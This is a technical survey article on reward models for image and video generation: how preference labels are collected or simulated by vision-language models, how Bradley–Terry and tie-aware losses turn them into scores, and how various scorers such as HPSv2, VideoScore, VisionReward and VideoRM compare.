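# Reward models for image and video generation trained on simulated human feedback

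## Reward models for images and video, and why human labels are replaced

A text-to-image or text-to-video generator is a program that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture or a clip. Developers first train it on a very large stock of captioned images or videos. This teaches it what pictures look like, but its outputs can still fall short of what people want. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists wrong numbers of objects, duplicated limbs and unattractive styles among the common faults. Developers therefore add a second stage of training that uses a reward model, a separate program that takes a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score. This training pushes the generator towards outputs with higher scores.

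Reward models first learned to judge quality from people, who looked at pairs of outputs and picked the better one. A growing share of the training feedback is now simulated, meaning preference labels or scores produced without a person looking at the output being judged.

### The generator

Most of the generators that developers tune in this way are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Video Diffusion Models*, describe diffusion as two chains of steps. The forward chain destroys a real image a little at a time. Each step shrinks the previous image slightly and adds random noise,

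x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε,

where ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise and β_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it goes in. After enough steps only noise remains. A neural network then learns the reverse chain, usually by guessing what noise went into a damaged image and paying a penalty equal to the squared error of the guess. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and applies the network over and over, with the prompt as a guide, until an image emerges. A video generator does the same to a whole stack of frames at once, which helps to keep them consistent with one another.

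Flow models replace the noisy chain with a straight line between a real clip and pure noise. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes rectified flow, the version that many recent video generators use. A point on the line is x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1, where x_0 is the clip and x_1 is the noise, and the network learns the direction x_1 − x_0. To generate a clip, the model starts from noise and follows that direction backwards. Neither training objective includes a term for whether anyone likes the result.

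### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt with a label saying which is better. Comparison suits human raters because it reveals small differences. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators score videos from 1 to 5 and compare them, and the annotators could often still choose between two videos they had scored equally.

To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for one prompt, then

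P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs, which makes the observed labels more probable.

Suppose the reward model scores picture A at 2.0 and picture B at 1.0. From the difference of 1.0, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. Choosing B also changes the scores more, because the slope of the loss is 0.73 in that case and 0.27 when the label matches the prediction. When the model already ranks a pair correctly, a mistaken label therefore does more harm than a correct label does good, which is a large part of why people in this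 field care about label quality. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

Annotators can rank several images at once instead of comparing them two at a time. Xu and colleagues asked theirs to rank between four and nine images for each prompt, and a ranking of nine without ties gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

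Once the reward model is ready, it can be used to tune the generator. The generator produces outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle repeats with new outputs. Human raters could not keep up with this loop, so even a project that relies wholly on human preferences needs a program to do the scoring.

### What human labels cost

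Xu and colleagues worked with a professional annotation company for two months to collect 136,892 compared pairs on 8,878 prompts, and inspectors checked every annotation. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) built a larger dataset, HPD v2, with 798,090 choices. They hired 57 contractors after a test that involved ranking 300 groups of images, and paid those who ranked images 20 yuan an hour. For *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators judged each of 918,315 image pairs on four dimensions, about 11 million judgements in all. For *HPSv3* (2025), between 9 and 19 people looked at each pair in the main part of the dataset.

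Liu and colleagues built VideoReward, a reward model for video, on 182,000 annotated triplets, each a prompt and two clips. The clips came from a pool of 108,000 made by 12 generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used the largest of these collections in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, training a reward model on about 5 million votes. Users cast these votes between April 2025 and June 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard where they compare images from competing generators without knowing which generator made which.

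Few of these projects publish a price per label, so the best guide is what evaluation studies pay crowd workers for similar tasks. Those payments rise with the time a task takes. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) paid workers $0.02 to answer one multiple-choice question about an image. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), the median task took 18 seconds, or $0.05 of work at about $10 an hour. Each annotation for *GenEval* (2023) involved a series of questions about an image and took a minute or two. 6,000 of these annotations cost $3,600 including platform fees, or $0.60 each.

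*Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun et al., 2024) estimates that labelling the second version of the Pick-a-Pic dataset at five cents per comparison would cost $47,950. That version has 959,000 preferences, while the first (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) had more than 500,000. The estimate is for buying the labels on the open market, since the actual labels came from users of a web application. In the paper's own method, five existing reward models label four images for each of 58,000 prompts. The labelling cost under $20, and generating the images cost $185.60. Four images make six pairs, so the labelling covered about 348,000 pairs, at a price per pair several hundred times lower than five cents.

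Video comparisons cost more to label than image comparisons partly because they take longer to watch. Raters can judge many image pairs at a glance, but for video they must watch both clips and may need to replay them. *SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark for long videos, based pay on the time needed to watch and compare, and its 3,793 judgements cost about $2,685, or $0.71 each. *Contrastive Sequential-Diffusion Learning* (2024) paid $0.50 for a video task of two to three minutes. At $0.50 per judgement, having three annotators label each of VideoReward's 182,000 triplets would cost $273,000. The true figure may well be lower because its clips run only three to six seconds, but costs of that order explain why video datasets stay small.

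A clip can also be good in one respect and bad in another, such as when it looks sharp but moves unnaturally. Liu and colleagues collected separate ratings for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. Three annotators rated each sample, and a further reviewer checked disagreements. *MJ-VIDEO* (2025) uses a more detailed rubric. Annotators marked each clip on 28 criteria and five broader aspects, then chose the better clip on each aspect and overall, which makes 72 annotations per pair. Collecting 5,421 overall preferences this way took almost 400,000 separate entries.

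Researchers discard some of the human labels they collect. For *Through the PRISM* (2026), three professionals judged each video pair on three qualities, and the researchers kept a pair only if all the verdicts other than ties favoured the same clip. This rule gives clean labels, but it removes the cases in which a rater had to weigh motion against looks, so a reward model trained on the remaining pairs gets little guidance on such trade-offs.

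### Why the labels age

Generators keep improving, so a preference dataset goes out of date and its cost can't be spread over many years. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier video preference datasets consist mostly of low-resolution clips about two seconds long, so a reward model trained on them learns to penalize glitches that newer generators no longer make and misses the fine detail and longer motion that now separate good clips from bad. Karthik and colleagues criticize Pick-a-Pic for the same reason, since its images are 512 pixels on a side and recent generators produce 1,024. The argument also applies to Liu and colleagues' own reward model, VideoReward, because the newest generator behind its training clips dates from September 2024.

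As generators improve, human raters also tend to agree less often about their outputs. Wu and colleagues tabulated how often two raters agreed for each pairing of generators in HPD v2. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker system, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Developers who want to improve a strong generator need comparisons among strong outputs. People disagree more often on those comparisons, so each label carries less information and developers need more of them.

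If the public splits 55 to 45 over two pictures, a standard test needs roughly 1,050 judgements to detect the preference nine times in ten. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that 14.2% of the comparisons it analysed in Pick-a-Pic were near-ties, where detecting a preference takes judgements on this scale.

### How often people agree

The most often quoted rates of agreement between two human raters are 65.3% on ImageReward's data, with a spread of 5.6 points, and 78.1% on HPD v2. Choosing at random would give 50%. Much of the difference between the two datasets probably comes from their images. ImageReward's test images all come from Stable Diffusion, while HPD v2 mixes images from nine generators of very unequal quality with some real photographs, so many of its pairs are easy to judge.

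Later studies report similar or somewhat higher agreement, though they measure it differently. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 image pairs and could declare a tie. When two annotators both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.49. Leaving out ties makes agreement look higher. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 for five professional video annotators, who had first rated a pilot batch and discussed their disagreements. Such training makes labels more consistent, but it may also make them less like the public's reactions.

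These agreement rates limit how accurately a program can predict a human rater's choice. If a share p of people prefer picture A, two people drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair in ImageReward's data had the same split, 65.3% agreement would correspond to 78 people against 22. A program that always chose the majority's favourite would then match a random rater 78% of the time, and no program could do better. The limit is lower if some pairs are lopsided and others even. The same calculation for HPD v2 gives 87%. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the limit on ImageReward's data but poor on HPD v2, so accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing the dataset.

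A reward model can agree with people more often than two people agree with each other, without detecting anything that people miss. HPS v2, the reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, reached 83.3% on HPD v2, above the 78.1% agreement between two people but below the 85.0% agreement between one person and the averaged ranking of many. Wu and colleagues attribute this to learning from many annotators, whose individual quirks cancel out, but minority tastes cancel out too. A Bradley–Terry model can accurately represent a 78–22 split as a modest difference in scores, yet a generator trained to raise its score will move towards the majority's preferred image every time.

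Disagreement also limits how low the training loss can go. In the worked pair above, if 73% of people prefer A, the scores of 2.0 and 1.0 are exactly right, but the average loss is still 0.58.

### Four things called simulated feedback

In its weakest sense, "simulated" human feedback can come from any reward model fitted to human choices. Xu and colleagues describe theirs as a "virtual evaluator". People judged the pairs it was trained on, and it then judges new images that no person has seen. The Arena reward model also learns from human votes, and only its judgments of new outputs are simulated.

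An AI annotator replaces human labellers. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) prompted GPT-4 Vision, a vision-language model (one that reads images together with text and answers in text), to score images on how well they followed the prompt, looks, fidelity and harmlessness. They turned the scores into 1.2 million preference choices and trained a new reward model on them. To argue that the labels were good enough, they used the two human agreement rates, 65.3% and 78.1%, as the standard to meet.

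Constructed pairs need no judge, because a researcher damages a copy of an image or clip and records the original as the better one. The label is almost certainly right about that particular damage, but it doesn't show which of two undamaged pictures people would prefer.

Borrowed labels come from existing reward models, as in the $20 dataset of Karthik and colleagues. Each of their five reward models compares every image with the other three for the same prompt, and an image's score is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Several of the five, including ImageReward and PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic), were themselves trained on human comparisons. The low price therefore excludes what others had already spent on raters, and the labels inherit the errors of those raters and of the models trained on their judgments.

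Whatever its source, the score is a proxy for human judgement. A generator that trains on it for long enough can keep raising the score while its outputs get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Ban and colleagues saw this even with the reward model built on 5 million human votes, and simulated labels add their own errors to the problem.

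## How a reward model turns labels into scores

Errors in a score can come from the reward model's design as well as from the labels. The design determines how much of a clip the model takes as input, what kind of output it gives and which loss fits that output to the labels.

### From a clip to a number

VideoReward, from Liu and colleagues, scores videos in the usual way. It samples two frames per second, so a five-second clip becomes ten frames, and resizes each to about 448 by 448 pixels. A vision encoder divides each frame into small patches and converts each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. A vision-language model (VLM) then processes these vectors together with the prompt. A VLM's last layer normally predicts the next word of an answer. VideoReward replaces it with a small linear layer, the output head, that converts a vector into a score.

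The later stages can detect only what appears in the sampled frames. At two frames per second, a flicker that lasts a tenth of a second can fall between two frames. Liu and colleagues found that more frames and higher resolution generally improved the scores, though both add computation. They also found that sampling frames at a fixed interval worked better for judging motion than sampling a fixed number of frames, especially when clips differed in length. This is probably because a fixed number spreads the frames further apart in a longer clip, which makes the same walking pace look faster.

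### Scorers built on CLIP

The older and cheaper design starts from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images, and each produces a single vector. The score for prompt x and image y is

s(x, y) = T · ⟨text vector of x, image vector of y⟩,

where the brackets stand for the inner product and T is a constant that CLIP learned in training. PickScore and HPSv2 both keep this structure and fine-tune a large CLIP model on human preferences.

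To train PickScore, *Pick-a-Pic* adapts a loss from language-model training. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two images into predicted probabilities that the user will prefer each one. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) describes the loss as the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, in this case the prediction and the user's choice. When the user picked a winner, this equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, the target is one half for each image, so the loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

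*Human Preference Score* (2023), which describes the predecessor of HPSv2, found that the original CLIP score mostly reflects how directly an image matches the prompt, while the fine-tuned score gives more weight to how the image looks. On pairs of images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, CLIP agreed with people 56.8% of the time and the fine-tuned model 61.5%. Two people agreed with each other 63.5% of the time.

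For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues trained only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder, a common precaution when data are limited. They chose settings such as the learning rate by results on the HPD v2 test set, so the model's 83.3% accuracy on that set is probably a little higher than it would be on fresh data.

These scorers are fast because each image goes through the encoder once and one text vector serves every image made from the same prompt. But the model combines the image and the prompt only in the final dot product, so it can't return to the image to check details such as whether a red cube is to the left of a blue one. The scorers also miss fine differences between good generators. *HPSv3* reports that HPSv2 gave identical scores to three of them, Playground v2.5, Infinity and Flux-dev.

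An image scorer rates a video one frame at a time, and the video's score is usually the average of those ratings. The average ignores frame order, so reversing or shuffling the frames would not change it. The scorer can detect a blurred face, but not a change in the face from one frame to the next.

How well an image scorer judges video depends partly on the length of the clip. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested image scorers on video preferences. On a benchmark of two-second clips, PickScore picked the clip that people preferred 75.4% of the time, slightly more often than the paper's own video model at 74.4%. On six-second clips, PickScore fell to 61.6% and HPSv2 scored 62.5%, while the paper's model scored 72.1%. Part of that lead may arise because the same three generators made the six-second test clips and most of the model's training clips. Processing the frames together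 does not guarantee high accuracy, since VideoScore does so and scored only 54.9% on the six-second clips.

### VideoScore and regression on ratings

In *MANTISSCORE*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) set out to "simulate fine-grained human feedback" for video with a model called VideoScore in later work. The model simulates feedback only in the weakest sense, since people provided most of its training labels.

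The dataset has 37,600 clips. Of these, 33,600 came from 11 generators, and people rated them on visual quality, temporal consistency, amount of movement, fit to the prompt and factual consistency. The other 4,000 are real videos, which the researchers gave the top mark on everything without having them rated. Twenty raters handled between 1,000 and 2,000 clips each, so most rated clips can have had only one rater. The researchers converted all the clips to eight frames per second. For one generator with a low frame rate, they inserted interpolated frames, so the raters saw smoother movement than that generator had produced.

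He and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM with 8 billion parameters in two versions. One writes five whole-number scores from 1 to 4 as text. The other has an output head that gives five decimal scores, and is trained to minimise the squared error (r − z)², where r is the model's score and z is the rater's. Each version took six hours to train on eight A100 processors.

The version of the reward model that writes text reached a Spearman correlation of 77.1 with human ratings, on a scale where 100 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. The regression version reached 75.7, and GPT-4o, the best of the general-purpose VLMs prompted for ratings, reached 23.0. On preference pairs from another benchmark, the regression version was much more accurate than the text version, at 78.5% compared with 59.0%. The text version's whole-number scores leave many pairs tied, whereas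 the regression version's decimals can separate them.

The test clips came from the same sources as the training clips, so some of the model's correlation may come from recognising which generator made a clip. On EvalCrafter, a benchmark with other raters and partly different generators, the regression version's correlation for visual quality was 42.4, compared with 84.7 on the original test clips. Liu and colleagues later tested VideoScore on pairs from newer generators, and it was correct 50.2% of the time, about the same as chance.

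### Point scores against pairs

Regression works best when every rater uses the scale the same way. He et al. had to correct several raters who marked too generously. This generosity matters less when raters compare two clips, because it applies to both.

Liu and colleagues could compare the two kinds of label directly because the same annotators had given both. They trained one copy of a 2-billion-parameter VLM on the point scores and another on the pairs, using increasing amounts of data. The Bradley–Terry version, trained on the pairs, was more accurate at every data size. They then compared several versions on a separate benchmark of pairs from modern generators. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage accuracy with tied pairs left out. The second is the accuracy with ties included as a third possible answer, using the tie threshold that works best for each model.

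| Training of the reward model | Visual quality | Motion quality | Fit to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point scores, squared error | 73.6 / 54.2 | 65.6 / 61.2 | 71.0 / 52.6 |
| Pairs, Bradley–Terry | 77.1 / 52.3 | 73.5 / 59.4 | 71.6 / 53.1 |
| Pairs, Bradley–Terry with ties | 76.3 / 60.5 | 72.4 / 64.6 | 72.1 / 53.6 |
| The same, with a separate marker for each quality | 75.7 / 59.7 | 74.7 / 66.0 | 72.2 / 53.8 |

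With ties left out, training on pairs instead of point scores improves the judgement of motion by about eight points and the judgement of fit to the prompt by less than one. Raters may find it harder to put a number on motion than to say which of two clips moves better. The benchmark favours models trained on pairs, because it consists of pairs itself. It also can't measure one advantage of point scores. A 2 on VideoScore's scale is meant to be average for any prompt, while Bradley–Terry scores can't be compared across prompts.

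### Making room for ties

When ties count, the plain Bradley–Terry model does badly on motion. It reaches 59.4%, hardly better than the 59.1% for random scores. Random scores presumably do that well because calling every pair a tie would be right about that often. Liu and colleagues found that the plain model often gave tied clips clearly different scores.

They replaced it with a version that has three outcomes. Writing a for e^(r(A)) and b for e^(r(B)), the probabilities are

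P(A preferred) = a / (a + θb)

P(B preferred) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(b + θa)].

The loss is the negative natural log of the probability of the outcome the annotator chose. The constant θ must be greater than 1, and a larger value makes ties more likely. At θ = 1, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. The published formula misplaces θ in its first line, so its probabilities do not add up to 1. The first line above corrects this by symmetry with the second.

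Liu and colleagues set θ to 5 by trial. Two clips with equal scores then tie with probability 0.67, and each wins with probability 0.17. If A scores one point higher than B, the probabilities are 0.35 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.58 for a tie. The ordinary model would give A 0.73. A's chance of winning reaches one half only at a gap of ln 5, or about 1.6 points. Training on a tied pair pulls the two scores together, since a tie is most likely when they are equal. In the table, the new loss adds eight points for visual quality and five for motion when ties count, but lowers each by about one point when they don't.

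The formula predates video generation. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Rao and Kupper added a threshold for ties to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967, and Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. These models treat a tie as a sign that two competitors are nearly equal, and they assume that ties are fairly rare. Neither assumption fits video well, because ties seem to make up more than half of the motion labels here, and an annotator may choose a tie because neither clip contains much motion to judge. *Reward Lightning* still uses the same loss with the same constant of 5.

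### Separate scores for looks, motion and prompt

VideoReward gives a separate score for each of the three qualities in the table. Models that give several scores usually attach the output head to the last position in the VLM's input, after both the video and the prompt, and compute every score from the vector at that position. With this design, Liu and colleagues found that the same clip could receive different visual quality scores when paired with different prompts.

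In the VLM, each position has access only to what comes before it. Their remedy uses this by placing a marker for visual quality and another for motion directly after the video and before the prompt, and a marker for fit to the prompt at the end. One shared linear layer converts the vectors at the three markers into scores, so the separation adds almost no computation. It helped most with motion, as the last row of the table shows. A drawback is that the motion score can't reflect what the user asked for, so a still lake gets the same score whether the prompt described calm water or a storm.

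To train a generator on all three qualities, Liu and colleagues take the simple average of the scores. This sets equal weights for motion and appearance, whereas other models learn the weights from people's overall choices.

### Checklists and the probability of "yes"

VisionReward learns that balance in a form that people can inspect. Its VLM answers 61 yes-or-no questions about an image or 64 about a video, such as whether the movement is smooth. Annotators first answered these questions for 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, about 5 million answers in all, and agreed with one another 89% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned a VLM on the answers and froze it. The score is then a weighted sum,

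R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where x_i is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no.

The weights come from logistic regression on preference pairs, which is the Bradley–Terry model with this sum as its score. If two clips differ in only one answer and that question has a weight of 0.5, the model predicts that 62% of people will prefer the clip with the yes. There are so few weights that 1,795 video pairs were enough to learn them. Anyone can see which questions raised or lowered a score. The model became more accurate as Xu and colleagues added questions.

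A given answer always adds the same amount to the sum, whatever the other answers are, so a ruined face lowers the score as much in a crowd scene as in a portrait unless another question captures the difference. A yes doesn't record degree, and two clips with identical answers always get the same score. Answering 64 questions also takes more computation than producing one score, and a hard yes or no provides no gradient, which a generator would need in order to learn how small changes in the picture alter the score.

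*RewardDance* (2025) uses the probability that a VLM answers "yes" as the score. The model needs no new output head, because a VLM already predicts words, and the score varies smoothly between 0 and 1. The input can include task instructions, reference examples and a chain of reasoning. *RewardDance* reports that the reward signal improved as the model grew from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and as the input became richer, though a model that large takes a lot of compute to run on every output of a generator in training. Differences between probabilities are also compressed near 1. Two outputs whose underlying scores are 4 and 6 on the logistic scale get probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998, so a clear difference between two good clips becomes a small difference in reward.

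### Reasons before scores

He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEOSCORE2*, had their model write an analysis of each clip before scoring it from 1 to 5 on visual quality, fit to the prompt, and physical and common-sense consistency. Fifteen annotators scored 27,168 clips and added short comments. Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial vision-language model, then expanded the comments into full rationales and proposed its own scores without seeing the annotators' scores.

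Where the human's and the model's marks for VideoScore2's training data were at most one point apart, the researchers kept the human mark. They averaged marks that were two points apart, and for larger gaps they ran the clip again. In a sample of 14,853 marks, 32% matched exactly and 14% were two points apart, so a model helped to set a noticeable share of the labels in a nominally human dataset. Another model, GPT-5-mini, edited the rationales to agree with the final marks, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". VideoScore2 therefore learned from some explanations that had been altered to fit the marks, which is a reason to be cautious about treating its analyses as the cause of its scores.

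The model first learned to imitate the rationales and marks, then went through reinforcement learning. For each clip it produced eight answers. Each answer received a reward of 1.0 if all three marks were right, 0.7 if one was off by a point, and less for further errors, down to zero if any mark was off by two. Performance peaked after about 300 steps, and further training lowered it on the researchers' own test.

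The reasoning helps on some tasks but not others. He et al. compared the first stage of training with and without rationales. On their own test of exact marks, rationales raised accuracy from 32.2% to 39.8%. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, they lowered it from 54.7% to 50.8% and from 58.6% to 52.4%. Training a generator depends mainly on ranking its outputs correctly, so this result counts against using rationales for that purpose. Rationales are also slow to produce. Most are 200 to 600 words long, and the VLM generates them piece by piece, whereas an output head needs a single pass.

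VideoScore2 multiplies the whole-number rating it chose by the probability it gave that rating, to avoid ties. This raised accuracy on one preference benchmark from 30.2% to 50.6%, but the published formula also lowers the score when the model is uncertain. If the model gives a 4 a probability of 0.55 and a 5 a probability of 0.45, the clip scores 2.2, which is less than a clip the model is certain deserves a 3. An average of the two ratings, weighted by probability, would give 4.45.

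### Scoring inside the generator

All of these models need finished frames, but most video generators work on a latent, a compressed version of the clip that a decoder turns into frames only at the end. Training the generator directly on a VLM's score therefore requires backpropagating through the decoder for every frame, which takes a lot of memory.

Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, avoid the decoder by building the reward model out of the generator. They take the first eight blocks of Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator that already processes noisy latents. A small attention layer condenses the blocks' output into one vector, which an output head turns into a score r. Professional annotators gave each training clip a pointwise label, marking its motion as acceptable or not, and the researchers left out borderline clips.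 During training, they add a random amount of noise to each clip, keep its label and apply the loss −ln σ(r) to acceptable clips and −ln(1 − σ(r)) to the others.

The model classified 84.2% of test clips correctly, averaged over noise levels, against 78.8% for VideoReward's motion score. The comparison favours the new model because its training clips were of the same kind as the test clips, portraits animated by Wan2.1. Its accuracy was still 83.4% when noise made up more than four-fifths of the input. Coarse movement may still be detectable at that noise level, but the model also receives the prompt and the opening frame, so some of its accuracy could come from associating certain scenes with bad clips.

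Mi and colleagues found that a latent reward model saves computation. When they tried to train the generator through the decoder on all 81 frames of a clip, they ran out of memory. Using only the first frame took 55 gigabytes and 72 seconds per training step. The latent reward model handled all 81 frames in 67 gigabytes and 51 seconds per step.

This design requires training on noisy latents. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller latent reward model on pairs of clips with identical noise added to both, and used it to steer a generator as it produced a video. By VideoReward's scoring, the steered videos beat the unsteered ones on motion 74.6% of the time. When the latent model was trained only on clean latents, the figure was 38.6%, so steering made the motion worse.

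A latent reward model is built from a particular generator, and a generator with a different compression scheme would need its own. The model Mi and colleagues built also scores only motion, so a developer who wants to improve visual quality or how closely the video follows the prompt needs another source of reward.

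## Labels from a vision-language model

AI annotators can label videos as well as images. In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (2024), Wu, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 Vision (GPT-4V) to label a video dataset called VideoPrefer, then trained a reward model, VideoRM, on the labels.

### From prompts to preferences

Wu and colleagues started with about 14,000 prompts. About 12,900 were a random sample from VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million prompts that users had written for video generators. The rest were captions of real clips from two older research datasets. For each prompt, they collected four clips from generators drawn at random from a pool of eight, except that when the prompt was a caption, one of the four was the real clip. Real footage makes up about 1.7% of the 54,000 clips.

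GPT-4V then rated sampled frames from each clip on a scale of 1 to 5, once for following the prompt and once for video quality, and gave a short reason for each rating. The instructions describe every point on the scale. For example, a 4 for following the prompt means a near match with minor deviations, and a 2 for quality means noticeable blur, washed-out colours or subjects that change from frame to frame.

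To get preferences, the researchers averaged each clip's two ratings and compared the averages. In one example, the prompt describes a man typing in his room while a cat watches. GPT-4V gave the four clips 5 and 3, 4 and 4, 4 and 2, and 5 and 3, with the rating for following the prompt first, so the averages are 4, 4, 3 and 4. Four clips make six pairs, but three of these are ties, which the training leaves out. The other three pairs show only that the third clip is the worst. Averaging also obscures a trade-off, because a lively clip that shows only the man's hand ties with two clips that match the prompt fully but have poor motion.

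The published total of 135,000 preference choices must count the two aspects separately, since six pairs for each of 14,000 prompts come to only 84,000. Training on the averaged ratings can therefore use at most about 84,000 pairs.

VideoRM extends HPSv2, the image scorer built on CLIP, to sequences of eight frames. Inside the image encoder, neighbouring frames exchange some of their features. A small transformer then combines the frames into one vector for the clip. The researchers froze HPSv2's encoders and trained only this transformer, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

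### AI labels against human labels

To test the AI labels, Wu and colleagues trained one version of VideoRM on VideoPrefer, another on existing human-labelled video datasets and a third on both. The table shows the percentage of human preferences that each version predicted correctly on three test sets. It also shows the results for two image scorers, which average their scores over a video's frames.

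| Reward model | TVGE | VBench | T2VQA-DB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 59.3 |
| PickScore | 64.7 | 53.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| VideoRM, human labels | 72.8 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| VideoRM, AI labels | 73.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| VideoRM, both | 73.7 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 67.5 |

The version trained on AI labels scored 0.6 points higher than the one trained on human labels, even though the human-label version had trained on other samples from the same three datasets as the tests. This gap is too small to settle which labels are better. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the T2VQA-DB test has only about 2,300 samples, so accuracy on it has a standard error of about one point from sampling alone.

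The human datasets were also smaller and less uniform. Together they hold about 91,500 choices on 2,500 prompts, before the researchers set aside the test samples. Nearly half of the choices come from VBench, where people judged 16 aspects, such as colour or smoothness of motion, mostly on different clips. VideoPrefer covers over five times as many prompts, with the same two questions for every clip. The result suggests that a large, varied set of AI labels can replace a smaller, less uniform set of human ones. It doesn't show that GPT-4V's label for a given pair is as good as a person's. Testing that would require both kinds of label on the same clips.

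The version of VideoRM trained on AI labels also relied on human feedback through HPSv2, which had learned from human choices. VideoRM learned from the AI labels how to combine frames that it could already judge individually. Training on either kind of label raised the average by six or seven points over HPSv2, so most of the gain probably comes from training on video rather than from the kind of label.

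On part of TVGE, GPT-4V agreed with people 69.65% of the time about how well a clip matched its prompt. LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM, reached 53.2%, barely above chance. Wu and colleagues considered GPT-4V reliable because human annotators agree with one another about 70% of the time. They also had VideoRM and HPSv2 choose from 32 clips for each of 200 prompts, and five annotators preferred VideoRM's picks 65% of the time. They then trained a generator with a method called DRaFT-V, using VideoRM as the reward model.

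### Choosing the annotator

VisionPrefer, the earlier image dataset by three of the same researchers, allows a closer comparison with human labels. Wu and colleagues used it to train VP-Score, a reward model with the same structure as ImageReward, so the two models differ mainly in their training data. VP-Score was more accurate on all three human test sets, scoring 66.3% against 65.1% on ImageReward's data, 79.4% against 74.0% on HPD v2 and 67.1% against 61.1% on Pick-a-Pic. But it was trained on 1.2 million AI choices, nearly nine times the number of human choices used to train ImageReward. It did not have the same lead over reward models trained on human datasets closer in size to its own. HPSv2 beat it by 3.9 points on HPD v2, and PickScore beat it by 3.4 points on Pick-a-Pic, though each was tested on the kind of data it had been trained on.

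In another experiment, GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA 1.6 each labelled about 1.2 million pairs by the same procedure, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels. GPT-4V's labels produced the most accurate reward model, followed by Gemini's. GPT-4V had also agreed best with people in a direct test on existing human data, with LLaVA well behind the other two. Three annotators are too few to show how closely agreement with people tracks reward model accuracy. If this pattern holds more widely, a developer can choose an annotator by testing candidates on a small human-labelled sample before paying for a million labels.

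GPT-4V gave most images the top mark for harmlessness, so those ratings rarely distinguish one image from another. The few low marks evidently carried useful information, though. A safety filter flagged 4.4% of the images that a generator tuned with VP-Score produced from unsafe prompts. When the researchers left the harmlessness ratings out of the reward model's training, the filter flagged 20.2%.

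### Where people and AI annotators disagree

In *SAFESORA*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) took a less favourable view of AI annotators. Their dataset has 51,691 human comparisons of video pairs, with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers also tagged each clip with any of 12 kinds of harm. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, frames from both clips in a pair to generate a preference label.

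GPT-4o agreed poorly with the crowdworkers on preferences. As the number of frames increased, agreement moved towards 50%, which is chance level. Agreement was lower on questions that depend on change over time, such as how much the objects in a clip move and interact. Dai and colleagues concluded that AI annotators could not yet replace people for this task.

GPT-4o and the crowdworkers agreed well on the harm labels. Dai and colleagues suggest that one frame is often enough to recognise harmful content. The mix of labels may also have raised the agreement. About 76% of the clips in the dataset have no harm label, so on a sample with the same mix, an annotator that never reported harm would label about 76% of the clips correctly. Its agreement on any single category, such as animal abuse, would be even higher. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o finds the harmful clips.

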